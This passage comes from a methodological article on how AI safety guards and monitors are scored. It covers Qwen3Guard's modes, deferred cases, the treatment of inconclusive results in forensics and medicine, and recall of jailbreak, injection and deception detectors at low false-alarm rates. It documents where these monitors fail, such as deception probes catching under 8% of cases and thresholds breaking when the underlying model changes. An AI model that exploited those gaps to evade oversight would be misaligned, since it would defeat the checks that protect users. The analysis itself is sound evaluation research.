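| Without the label | 71.1 | 70.2 | 86.1 | 85.8 |
| With it, strict | 66.2 | 67.9 | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| With it, loose | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.3 | 85.1 |
| With it, better mode | 80.9 | 80.2 | 90.9 | 89.4 |

With the better mode chosen for each benchmark, the three-label model beats the two-label model on most benchmarks, as the team points out, and the gains on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation are large. But in either fixed mode, its average is slightly lower than the two-label model's, so the whole 3.6-point gain in the average comes from choosing the mode separately for each benchmark. The experiment also doesn't show whether adding the label is better than moving the two-label model's threshold, which would have given a deployer a similar choice.

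On responses, the label did help a little without any switching between modes. The average rose from 82.2 to 83.1 in strict mode, and choosing the better mode added only 0.3 more. About four-fifths of the rise to 83.1 came from one benchmark, a set of reasoning traces that the team annotated itself.

### Testing the defence

Part of the defence is well supported. Loose mode is better on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation by 11 to 14 points in all three model sizes, and strict mode is better on Aegis by 14 to 15. These gaps are too large and consistent to be luck. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper from another Alibaba group on a competing guard model, reports the same pattern from the group's own runs of the models. A deployer whose policy resembles OpenAI Moderation's would do better with loose mode.

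However, the team chose each mode by its test score, and in several places the choice cannot reflect policy. On responses from XSTest, a benchmark of prompts that sound dangerous but often aren't, the published average uses loose mode for the 0.6B and 8B models and strict mode for the 4B model, even though the benchmark's policy is the same for all three. The multilingual responses are a clearer case because the benchmark has the same conversations in 17 languages. For the 8B model, the average uses strict mode in Japanese and Korean and loose mode in the other languages listed. These switches add only tenths of a point, but they show that the team took the higher score instead of matching the mode to the benchmark's policy.

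Two benchmarks can also favor different modes even if they define harm the same way. The invented classifier has a higher F1 in loose mode on the original traffic and in strict mode on the evenly mixed test set, although both sets use the same definition of harm. Its average F1 over the two sets is about 51% in strict mode, 60% in loose mode and 67% when the better mode is chosen for each set. Differences in how common harm is may likewise explain some of the gaps between real benchmarks.

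The comparison with rival guards is the larger problem, because PolyGuard and WildGuard each had one setting for all seven benchmarks while Qwen3Guard had two. To show how models perform after deployers adjust them, an evaluator has to adjust every model. This is possible even for a guard that writes only "safe" or "unsafe", because the guard assigns a probability to each word and the evaluator can move the threshold on that probability.

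*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a guard for model responses, reports that setting a separate threshold for each benchmark raised average F1 by about three points. The guard still uses a single rule, because the distribution a request comes from is unknown in deployment. If PolyGuard gained as much from such an adjustment, it would match Qwen3Guard's 90.0. This is only a rough estimate, because the three points come from a different model and a different task.

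Their reason for keeping one rule doesn't fully answer the Qwen team, because a deployer does know its own policy. But the deployer has to set the mode before the traffic arrives, without labels to check it against. *Qwen3Guard*, a documentation page for Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail software, shows strict mode as the default and one setting in the code that lets controversial content pass. An operator whose users send both kinds of prompt would get a score closer to one of the fixed-mode averages than to 90.0.

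### What a fair comparison would need

An evaluator could choose the mode based on each benchmark's written policy. Someone who has not seen the scores would read the annotation guidelines, decide whether borderline content counts as harmful, and publish the decision and the reason. The same mode would apply to every model size and translation. Where the guidelines are vague, the evaluator could choose the mode on held-out examples and score the classifier on the rest.

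Choosing the mode on held-out data would probably not, by itself, change the 90.0 much. The modes differ by more than ten points, so a modest sample from ToxicChat or Aegis would usually pick the same one as the full test set. Choosing thresholds on test data can inflate the score more when there are many settings to choose from. HaloGuard 2.0 reports the effect for its own two-threshold rule. Average F1 was 83.3 when the thresholds were chosen on half of every benchmark and scored on the other half, compared with 83.6 when they were chosen and scored on the same data.

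The result would change if every model were treated the same way, either by taking its threshold from the same held-out examples or by keeping one setting throughout. The two approaches are easy to mix by accident. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail that also handles images, calibrates its own model's thresholds on held-out data but runs most rivals at their default settings. Calibrating on held-out data is more careful than choosing thresholds by test score, but it still gives the new model an adjustment that most of the others didn't get.

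A measure without a threshold, such as the area under the precision-recall curve, avoids the question of mode, but it measures how well a model ranks inputs, not how well it labels them. The guard model in *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) had the best average F1 on held-out benchmarks but only came close to the best average area under the curve.

### How papers of 2026 score Qwen3Guard

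Qwen3Guard has become a common baseline, but later papers score it in different ways. Some report results for both modes. Ovalle and colleagues, who built Iris, evaluated Qwen3Guard in both modes and treated it as a reference point because it applies its own built-in policy instead of theirs. *CHILLGuard* (2026), which covers a guard model for Chinese, lists the two modes in separate rows. For one group of five harm categories, the 0.6B Qwen3Guard model averages 51.4 in loose mode and 71.8 in strict mode.

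*YuFeng-XGuard* also lists Qwen3Guard's scores in both modes, so the calculation can be repeated on new data. Over ten sets of prompts, the 8B model averages 78.1 in loose mode and 77.7 in strict mode, while PolyGuard averages 79.4. Taking the better mode for each set would raise Qwen3Guard's average to 81.9 (calculated here), so again it overtakes PolyGuard only by switching modes between sets. On responses, its averages in the two modes, 82.6 and 83.6, are higher than those of every other model except the YuFeng models.

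Other papers report a single figure, but they choose it differently. HaloGuard 2.0 and PGuard use strict mode. *RealGuard* (2026) labels its Qwen3Guard rows "loose", which is the weaker mode on English responses in the Qwen team's own tables. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) averages the two modes. Averaging removes the advantage of picking the higher-scoring mode, but it can produce a score that neither mode achieves. On the RTP-LX prompts, for example, the modes score 85.0 and 48.8, which average to 66.9.

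In some papers it is hard to tell which mode was used. The scoring rule in *DARWIN* (2026) treats Qwen3Guard's answer as safe or unsafe and does not mention the third label. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports mapping other models' labels to safe and unsafe, which fits either mode.

These choices can change which guard appears to be ahead, and by how much. The table in *HaloGuard 1.0* uses Qwen3Guard's strict scores, which average 86.2, without naming the mode. The paper reports a lead of 3.9 points over the strongest rival average, PolyGuard's 87.0. The lead would be 0.9 points against Qwen3Guard's own published average of 90.0. The strict figure is the fairer comparison for a guard that keeps its settings fixed, but a reader who knows only the 90.0 would struggle to see where the 86.2 came from.

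The choice of mode determines whether HaloGuard 2.0 ranks above Qwen3Guard's 8B model. On six sets of English responses, HaloGuard averages 83.63 and Qwen3Guard averages 83.57 in strict mode. Using the better mode for each set would raise Qwen3Guard's average to 83.88 (calculated here). HaloGuard's developers also used the test sets to set its thresholds, and its held-out average of 83.3 is below Qwen3Guard's strict score. They call their model's lead in the main comparison small and put more weight on its being a tenth of the size.

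## What happens to the error rate when deferred cases are left out?

An evaluator who does not want to count "controversial" as either safe or unsafe can leave those cases out of the score. Evaluators can do the same with any classifier that may defer, which means leaving a case to a person or another model. Researchers have studied such classifiers since the 1950s, under the names "classification with a reject option" and "selective classification". Deferring hard cases is often sensible, but an error rate calculated only over the decided cases describes the easier ones, and readers will tend to apply it to all cases.

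### When deferring is worth the cost

The standard rule for when to defer comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read characters. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, summarize the model behind it. Every wrong decision has a cost, every deferral has a cost, and the best classifier defers when its preferred answer is not probable enough. If an error costs 1, a deferral costs c and the likelier label has probability p, then deciding has an expected cost of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore defer when

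p < 1 − c

A safety classifier's two kinds of error are rarely equally serious. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 100, and a deferral costs 0.8 for the time of a reviewer who is always right. The expected costs per conversation in the invented example are then as follows.

| Band | Chance of harm | Flag | Clear | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 37.7% | 0.62 | 37.7 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 2.7% | 0.97 | 2.7 | 0.80 |
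| Low | 0.17% | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

The policy with the lowest penalty is to flag the high band, defer the middle and clear the low, but this depends heavily on the penalty set for each outcome. If a deferral carried a penalty of 1, flagging the middle band would carry a lower penalty than deferring it. If the penalty for a miss were no higher than for a false alarm, the high band would be the first candidate for deferral, because a 37.7% chance of harm is much closer to even odds than 2.7%.

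Costs like these are hard to agree on, so a second approach avoids them. The developer fixes coverage, the share of cases that the classifier decides itself, and looks for the lowest error rate among those cases. (This is not the "set coverage" of conformal prediction.) Plotting that error rate against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve, which Pugnana and Ruggieri credit to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010).

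### Two denominators for the same errors

The error rate on that curve is the selective risk. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, set beside it a second rate, the generalised risk, which has the same numerator:

selective risk = errors on decided cases / decided cases

generalised risk = errors on decided cases / all cases

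Generalised risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage. Selective risk is useful to someone who has a decision from the classifier and wants to know how far to trust it. Generalised risk is the chance that a case entering the system will end in a "silent" failure, an error that nobody reviews.

With the middle band deferred, the invented classifier decides 9,084 of 10,000 conversations, so coverage is 90.8%. It makes 114 errors on them (99 false alarms and 15 misses), which gives a selective risk of 1.25% and a generalised risk of 1.14%. Like accuracy, both rates can look good when harm is rare, even if the classifier flags none of it. If the classifier deferred the high band too, its selective risk would fall to 0.17%, even though it would never flag anything.

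Recall and the false-alarm rate are more useful here, and they depend on what the evaluator does with the 916 deferred conversations.

| Treatment of the deferred conversations | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the score | 60 / 75 = 80% | 99 / 9,009 = 1.1% |
| All cleared | 60 / 100 = 60% | 99 / 9,900 = 1.0% |
| All flagged | 85 / 100 = 85% | 990 / 9,900 = 10.0% |
| All reviewed without error | 85 / 100 = 85% | 99 / 9,900 = 1.0% |
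| Reviewer catches 15 of 25, wrongly flags 45 of 891 | 75 / 100 = 75% | 144 / 9,900 = 1.45% |

The 80% in the first row correctly measures the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flagged, but only among those it decided. The classifier flags 60 of the 100 harmful conversations by itself. The whole system catches between 60 and 85, depending on the reviewer, and 75 with the fallible reviewer in the last row.

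If d is the share of harmful cases deferred, r the recall on decided cases and h the share of deferred harmful cases that the reviewer catches, then

end-to-end recall = (1 − d) × r + d × h

In the example this is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × h. Leaving out the deferred cases amounts to assuming that h equals r, so that the reviewer would catch 20 of the 25. A reviewer could catch more or fewer, and the classifier's recall on other cases is no evidence of which.

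### When the deferred cases are the harmful ones

By the same formula, end-to-end recall rises by d as the reviewer goes from catching nothing to catching everything. Here d is 25%, which is not apparent from the overall coverage of 90.8% because nearly all the traffic is benign.

Suppose the classifier also deferred the 15 harmful conversations in the low band. This is an extreme case, since no real score would pick out exactly those conversations. Coverage would drop from 90.8% to 90.7%, which few readers would notice. But recall on decided cases would rise from 80% to 100%, because the denominator would no longer include the harmful conversations the classifier had missed. If nobody reviewed the deferred cases, the system would still catch only 60 of the 100 harmful conversations.

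Random deferral would not distort recall in this way. If the classifier flagged the high band and deferred 916 conversations chosen at random, about nine of those deferred would be harmful, and recall on the rest would stay near 60%. Leaving out cases distorts recall when the reason for leaving them out is related to whether the classifier would have got them right.

Leaving out deferred cases can also change the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Pugnana and Ruggieri derive a band of scores whose removal never lowers the AUROC measured on the remaining cases, and raises it if the band contains any cases. Their stated aim is to build classifiers that abstain where their ranking is worst, for uses such as credit scoring. The band they derive is not always in the middle of the score range. In the invented example, deferring the middle band raises recall from 60% to 80% but lowers AUROC slightly,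 from 0.901 to 0.895. AUROC falls because the harmful conversations in the middle band already outrank most benign ones.

### Averaging over every threshold

Researchers who want to compare methods for deciding when to defer without choosing a particular coverage usually use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the selective risk over all coverages from 0 to 1. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, call it the foremost metric for such systems.

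Traub and colleagues object that the selective risk should not be averaged. Suppose a classifier makes one error in 20 cases, on the case about which it is most confident. Its selective risk is 100% when it decides only that case, 50% when it decides the two most confident cases, and 5% when it decides all 20. The average over the 20 possible coverages is 18%. If the error had been on the tenth most confident case instead, the average would be 3.8%. One error on a high-confidence case can therefore raise the average more than several errors on less confident cases.

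Zhou and colleagues derive the exact weights. If G is the share of cases with confidence no higher than that of a given case, an error on that case counts

−ln(1 − G)

times. An error at the 99th percentile of confidence has a weight of 4.6, and one at the median has 0.69. Confident errors deserve more weight, since a reviewer is least likely to see them. The dispute is over how much.

Traub and colleagues propose averaging the generalised risk instead, and call the result AUGRC. An error's weight is then proportional to its position in the ranking, so the error at the 99th percentile counts about twice as much as the one at the median. In the 20-case example the two averages become 5% and 2.75%. For simple right-or-wrong scoring, AUGRC has a closed form:

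AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

Here acc is the accuracy with nothing deferred, and AUROC_f measures how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. With 90% accuracy, AUGRC is 0.05 if the confidence scores are random and 0.005 if they rank every wrong answer below every right one. Raising either acc or AUROC_f while holding the other fixed always improves AUGRC. This is not true of AURC, which on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, gave a better score to the method with lower accuracy and lower AUROC_f. A few of the better method's 446 errors were made with very high confidence, on images whose labels were ambiguous or wrong.

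In a larger comparison, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image data sets, and the three best scores differed between AURC and AUGRC on five of the six. The rankings under each metric remained stable when they resampled the test data 500 times, so the differences are unlikely to be due to which test images happened to be chosen. They did not test safety classifiers. With a plain error count, AUGRC would also give little weight to missed harm when harm is rare, although their definition allows other measures of error.

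Generalised risk has its own weakness at any single threshold. It does not penalise deferrals, so a classifier that defers every case has a generalised risk of zero. AUGRC avoids this problem by averaging over all coverages, including 100%, but a developer who quotes generalised risk at one threshold does not. Forensic scientists have argued for years over a very similar way of counting.

### Inconclusive findings in firearms examination

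A firearms examiner compares the marks on two bullets or cartridge cases and reports an identification (the same gun fired both), an elimination (different guns fired them) or an inconclusive result. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* cites a US Supreme Court opinion under which judges should ordinarily consider the method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit such testimony.

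*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) reports one of the largest tests, which the FBI carried out with the Ames Laboratory. In it, 173 volunteer examiners made 8,640 comparisons whose true answers the experimenters knew. The estimated false identification rate was 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases.

*Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions* (Hofmann, Carriquiry and Vanderplas, 2021) describes four ways to score an inconclusive result: ignore it, or count it as correct, as an error, or as an elimination. *Inconclusives, errors, and error rates in forensic firearms analysis* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) applies all four to the first round of the FBI–Ames study.

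| Error rate if inconclusives are | Bullets, same gun | Bullets, different guns | Cartridge cases, same gun | Cartridge cases, different guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 3.67% | 2.04% | 2.31% | 1.86% |
| Correct | 2.92% | 0.70% | 1.76% | 0.92% |
| Errors | 23.42% | 66.19% | 25.63% | 51.50% |
| Eliminations | 23.42% | 0.70% | 25.63% | 0.92% |

In 2,842 comparisons of bullets from different guns, examiners made 20 false identifications and 961 correct eliminations, and called the other 1,861 inconclusive. The error rate is 0.70% if the inconclusives count as correct and 66.19% if they count as errors. Leaving them out gives 2.04%, nearly triple the lowest rate, so dropping undecided cases does not always give the most flattering result. The first row of the table shows the selective risk within each class, and the second row shows the generalised risk. For a safety classifier, dropping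 deferred cases gives a higher recall than clearing them all would, but a lower recall than having a perfect reviewer decide them.

The case for not counting inconclusives as errors is that an examiner who reports one has made no false statement about the gun, and that some bullets carry too few marks to support any answer. *Blind testing in firearms*, a report on a quality-control program, compares an inconclusive result to the detection limit of a toxicology test. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) defend counting inconclusive results in their study of handwriting examiners as neither correct nor wrong. Scored this way, the invented classifier catches 60% of harmful conversations, misses 15% and defers 25%, with each rate reported separately.

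The main argument against ignoring inconclusive results is that it rewards examiners for avoiding hard cases, since only the decisions they felt safe making are scored. Counting inconclusive results as correct also creates a bad incentive, because an examiner could answer "inconclusive" for a whole career and never make an error, as Hofmann and colleagues point out. *A call for open science in forensics* objects that each examiner's personal boundaries for "inconclusive" directly affect measured accuracy. A developer who sets a classifier's deferral band has the same influence over its selective risk.

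Dorfman and Valliant give some evidence that inconclusive results depend on more than the quality of the marks. When examiners in the FBI–Ames study saw the same bullets again, they chose the same category 79.0% of the time for bullets from one gun and 64.7% of the time for bullets from different guns. In another study, software that compared one type of mark gave no inconclusive results and had an error rate of 1.25%, while examiners called 28.2% of a subset of the comparisons inconclusive. Those marks apparently held enough information for an answer. But the study covered only one brand and model of gun, and Dorfman and Valliant are reluctant to generalize from it.

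They also worry that examiners who know they are being tested will choose "inconclusive" in cases where they would make an identification in real casework. A fixed classifier has no such motive, but its developer might, because a wide deferral band carries no penalty on a benchmark, whereas in a product somebody has to pay for every review. If the developer later narrows the band, the error rate measured with the wide band is a poor guide to the product's error rate.

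Dror and Scurich, who criticize current practice, want to score each inconclusive result as right or wrong depending on the pair of bullets. According to Dorfman and Valliant, the proposal is to have experts judge beforehand whether each pair supports a definite answer, or to let the examiners' majority verdict decide. Opponents reply that the only established fact is which gun fired the bullet, and that majority votes lead to paradoxes. The firearms examiners' own association has accepted that an inconclusive answer in a proficiency test can be incorrect, but *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* criticizes the association's report for not explaining how to tell when it is. In the test under discussion, almost half of the answers were inconclusive.

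Dorfman and Valliant conclude that without such a standard, the studies can only put bounds on the error rate. Researchers still disagree about how to count inconclusives. *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies* (2025) lists some who treat them as potential errors and others, such as Arkes and Koehler, who argue that error rates may ignore them.

### Unreadable scans in medicine

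Medical researchers face the same problem when a scan is too poor to read. The usual table for a diagnostic test has two rows, positive and negative, and two columns, diseased and healthy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends adding a third row for indeterminate results to make a 3×2 table. The three-band table in the invented example already has this form if we read its rows as "flagged", "deferred" and "cleared".

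The guidance also recommends a conservative way to calculate error rates from the table, called "intention to diagnose". It counts an unreadable scan as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. For the invented classifier, this gives 60% recall and a 10.0% false-alarm rate, because every case in the middle band counts as wrong. Accepting both labels gave 85% and 1.0% because it counted all those cases as right. No single rule for the middle band would produce either pair of figures.

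Schütz (2013) measured the effect in studies of CT scans for narrowed heart arteries. The dissertation, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, is based on a 2012 paper with Schlattmann and Dewey. Of 120 eligible studies, 26, covering 2,298 patients, gave enough detail for both calculations.

| Pooled result | Unreadable scans left out | Intention to diagnose |
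|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (recall) | 98.2% | 92.7% |
| Area under the curve | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 9.1 | 4.4 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The share of diseased patients the scan misses rises from 1.8% to 7.3%. This fourfold increase is easy to overlook because both sensitivities are above 90%. The positive likelihood ratio, which measures how much a positive scan should raise the odds of disease, falls by half. Schütz concludes that the second column shows more realistically what the test can do in a clinic.

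Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, disagree. They treat an unreadable scan as missing data. Suppose that, among patients with the disease, whether a scan is readable has nothing to do with whether it would have been positive. Then

P(positive | diseased, readable) = P(positive | diseased)

and leaving out the unreadable scans gives the right sensitivity. The same reasoning holds for healthy patients and specificity. In simulations built on this assumption, with a tenth of the results missing, leaving them out gave almost exactly the true values, while intention to diagnose put both sensitivity and specificity about 12% too low. Applied to the 26 heart studies, their own method gave a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 87.5%, against 91.7% and 76.2% for intention to diagnose.

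Their mathematics is sound, but the result depends on the assumption. A urine sample contaminated by accident, their example, meets it. A verdict lost to a server timeout probably would too, and an evaluator could leave it out with little harm. A classifier that defers because its score is in the middle violates the assumption by design, since the score determines both whether it defers and what it would have answered. Garbled verdicts may be random, or they may come mostly from long and disguised prompts on which the guard would have failed anyway.

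The way deferred cases are counted matters more for some tests than for others. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* reports on a needle test for breast cancer in which some results are merely "suspect". The conventional calculation gave a sensitivity of 97.0%, close to the best case of 97.4%, while the worst case was 84.8%. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, 78 of the 285 heart vessels examined in candidates for a valve replacement were unreadable. Including them cut accuracy from 87% to 66% and the share of positive readings that were right from 56% to 27%. The share of negative readings that were right stayed at 95%, as one would expect if the unreadable vessels counted as positive. A doctor who uses the scan only to rule out disease would therefore order more follow-up tests because of the unreadable vessels, but would not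 falsely reassure more patients.

### Undecided cases in safety evaluations

Some safety evaluations from 2026 already use some of these treatments, but not under their forensic or medical names. Ovalle and colleagues' rule for unusable verdicts amounts to intention to diagnose, and Oblakov and colleagues' rule to ignoring inconclusives.

The household-agent tests by Zhao and colleagues show how wide the bounds can be. One agent was confirmed to have finished safely in 23.0% of all scored runs and 31.4% of those with a clear outcome, so about 27% of the runs had no clear outcome. The true rate would be 23.0% if none of the unclear runs ended safely and about 50% if all of them did. The 31.4% is the right estimate only if the unclear runs ended safely as often as the clear ones.

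Some evaluations don't penalize declining to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) tested language models that check scientific claims and may abstain. It set no penalty for abstaining, but penalized wrongly supporting or wrongly refuting a claim. Under Chow's rule, a model that isn't penalized for abstaining should do so unless it is certain. The paper avoids that result by controlling coverage and plotting risk against it. It found that abstaining on low-confidence claims reduced risk substantially at moderate coverage, even though accuracy differed only modestly between models. An evaluation of a safety monitor can't leave deferrals unpenalized, because somebody still has to block each undecided conversation or let it through.

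### Counting the reviewer's errors

Passing a case to a person also doesn't make the decision correct. Traub and colleagues describe a metric that Kivlichan and colleagues introduced in 2021 for models that work with human moderators. The metric counts no errors on reviewed cases, so it measures how well the system would work with perfect moderators. Later papers used it with only 0.5% of cases reviewed, so the assumption can have little effect on the overall results. It could still inflate recall if that 0.5% contained much of the harmful material.

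The alternative is to measure the reviewer too. In research on "learning to defer", developers train the deferral rule on the human's past answers as well as the correct ones, so that the classifier passes on a case when the human is more likely to get it right, instead of whenever the classifier is unsure. The quantity to minimize is then

system error = (classifier's errors on decided cases + reviewer's errors on deferred cases) / all cases

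The fallible reviewer in the invented example misses 10 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 45 benign ones. Added to the classifier's 114 errors, this makes 169 errors in 10,000 cases, or 1.69%. Flagging the high band and clearing everything else, with no reviewer, produces 139 errors. The review catches 15 more harmful conversations but raises 45 more false alarms, so it is an improvement only if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, even ignoring the reviewer's time.

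Under the earlier assumption that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, review is clearly better than clearing the middle band, but it is no longer better than flagging it. The reviewer's mistakes alone carry an average penalty of (10 × 100 + 45 × 1) / 916, or 1.14 per conversation, compared with 0.97 for flagging. Deferral came out ahead in the original calculation because the reviewer was assumed to be always right. To check that assumption, an operator needs somebody other than the reviewer under test to provide correct labels for a sample of the deferred conversations.

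## How do the threshold, the unit counted and the number of attempts change the result?

Even when a classifier decides every case without a reviewer, its recall depends on where the operator sets the threshold, whether the evaluator counts messages or whole conversations, and how many attempts the attacker gets. Changing any of these can move a reported rate by tens of percentage points, even if the classifier stays the same.

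### High AUROC with low recall

AUROC averages recall over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%, but most operators can tolerate a rate of only a few percent. A detector that caught nothing at false-alarm rates below 1% and everything from 1% up would have an AUROC of 0.99, yet an operator whose limit was 0.9% would catch nothing with it.

Real scores are usually less extreme. Suppose the benign and the harmful scores each follow a bell curve of the same width, with the harmful curve shifted up by d standard deviations. Then

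AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

recall at false-alarm rate f = Φ(d − z_f)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z_f is the value that a share f of a standard normal distribution exceeds.

| AUROC | Recall at 5% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

The invented classifier also has an AUROC of 0.90, but it catches 60% of harmful conversations at a 1% false alarm rate because so many of them are in its top band. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore differ by a factor of two or more in the share of harmful conversations they catch at the false alarm limit that matters.

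Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested four jailbreak detectors on four open chat models and twelve families of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The detectors read the model's internal signals. Average AUROC reached 0.962, but no detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over the families, at a 1% false-alarm target. MTK, the detector that reached 0.962, caught 17.4% at 1% and 74.2% at 5%. On another model, the share of attacks it caught from one family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-alarm rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, so either figure alone would be a poor summary of the detector.

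*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports both measures for probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations. Bajwa and Poesio tested each probe on held-out examples similar to its training data and on a different kind of data.

| Probe and test data | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, similar data | 0.996 | 94.4% |
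| High-stakes requests, real conversations | 0.755 | 7.3% |
| Sycophancy (last token), similar data | 0.976 | 86.2% |
| Sycophancy (last token), arithmetic | 0.879 | 20.0% |
| Sycophancy (attention), arithmetic | 0.861 | 5.0% |
| Deception, role-play | 0.706 | 7.8% |

The two sycophancy probes have almost the same AUROC on arithmetic, but at a 1% false-alarm rate one catches four times as many cases as the other. An earlier study, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), found that its best probe caught 43% of high-stakes requests at the same rate, compared with 55% for the best language-model baseline. It concluded that neither was good enough to use alone where false alarms directly affect users.

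AUROC and recall at a low false-alarm rate can move in opposite directions. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared detectors of prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker hides in the data an agent reads. Giving one detector the user's request raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91 but cut its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 20.1% to 9.0%. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found the reverse with a probe that predicts refusals. Training it only on the low-false-alarm part of the curve lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised recall at a 10% false-alarm limit from 77.8% to 81.1%. Gao calls that result exploratory because the test results were already known. A version aimed at a 5% limit lowered recall.

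Some detectors do well on both measures. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a fine-tuned injection detector caught 98.4% of attacks at 1% false alarms on data like its training data. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites a test by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which deception probes had an AUROC above 0.998 and missed only 4% of deceptive responses at 1% false alarms on one dataset. But the benign cases in that test were control responses, which Bajwa and Poesio describe as transcripts unrelated to deception. Honest answers to the same questions would probably be harder to tell apart from deceptive ones.

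AUROC is still a reasonable choice for a study that is not about deployment. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it to measure how well a model's internal states separate truth from lies, and leaves strict false-alarm limits to future work. The score is inflated only if readers take it as the performance of a working lie detector.

### Thresholds chosen on the test data

The easy way to set a threshold for reporting recall at 1% false alarms is to sort the benign test cases by score and put the threshold just below the top 1%. As with Qwen3Guard's choice of mode, an operator can't do this in advance. Liu used this method and acknowledged that it favors the detectors. *PIDS-Bench* used it only to see what was achievable in principle, and called the result an oracle "requiring label access no deployed detector has".

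The advantage has two sources. One is chance variation in the sample, because a threshold fitted to a few hundred benign cases depends on a handful of scores. This effect was small in the Iris results. The other, which can be much larger, is the difference between the benign cases in the test and those in real traffic.

Tehabsim and colleagues measured the second effect by setting thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 benign prompts from a curated set of instructions. On prompts from real users, MTK's false-alarm rate at those thresholds was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. With Llama-2, the curated threshold gave an average recall of 96.5%, and a threshold set on real-user prompts gave 57.0%. A developer who reported "96.5% recall at 5% false alarms" would be quoting a false-alarm rate that the threshold does not achieve on real traffic. Thresholds set on equally small samples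 of real-user prompts gave lower false-alarm rates, so the small sample size does not explain the result.

Gao set every threshold on separate benign cases before the test. Two monitors for an agent exposed to prompt injections had thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate below 10%, but their actual rates were 18.7% and 20.0%. *DreamGuard* likewise set its thresholds on one benchmark and kept them for three others. Its false-alarm rate was 3.7% on the first benchmark and between 9.8% and 29.4% on the other three.

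A strict limit also needs many benign cases. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent benign cases. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is above α is then (1 − α)^m, so 95% confidence requires

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

To set a threshold, the procedure needs at least 59 suitable cases for a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One of Gao's tests had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao reported that the monitor had abstained, but a careless evaluator might have reported a false-alarm rate of 0%.

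The threshold that gives this confidence may be stricter than necessary. On a test of high-stakes requests, Gao's best monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64.2% of cases under a 5% limit on false alarms. But its measured false-alarm rate was only 0.7%, so a looser threshold might have caught more cases without breaking the limit. A recall figure should be reported with both the target false-alarm rate and the rate measured in the same test.

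A threshold that meets its target can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In *PIDS-Bench*, the strong detector's precision at its operating threshold falls from 89.3% when one input in ten is an attack to 7.0% when one in a thousand is.

### When the underlying model changes

A probe reads the activations of a particular model, so replacing the model can shift the probe's scores. *Operating-Point Failure* measures what happens if the operator leaves the probe and its threshold alone:

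1. Train a linear probe on harmful and benign prompts, using the activations of the old model.
2. Set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of benign prompts.
3. Replace the old model with its successor, and keep the probe and the threshold.
4. Run the same test prompts through both models and compare the error rates.

In the paper, Shire and Kim did this for 16 public updates and also tested two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 comparisons. For each comparison, they trained five probes and re-split the benign prompts 1,000 times so that the result would not depend on a single lucky threshold. They counted a comparison as showing damage if the false-alarm rate doubled or halved, which happened in 11 of the 18. The probe flagged too much in ten of those and too little in one.

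| Update | False-alarm rate | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 1.01% → 15.12% | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | about 1% → about 0.06% | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

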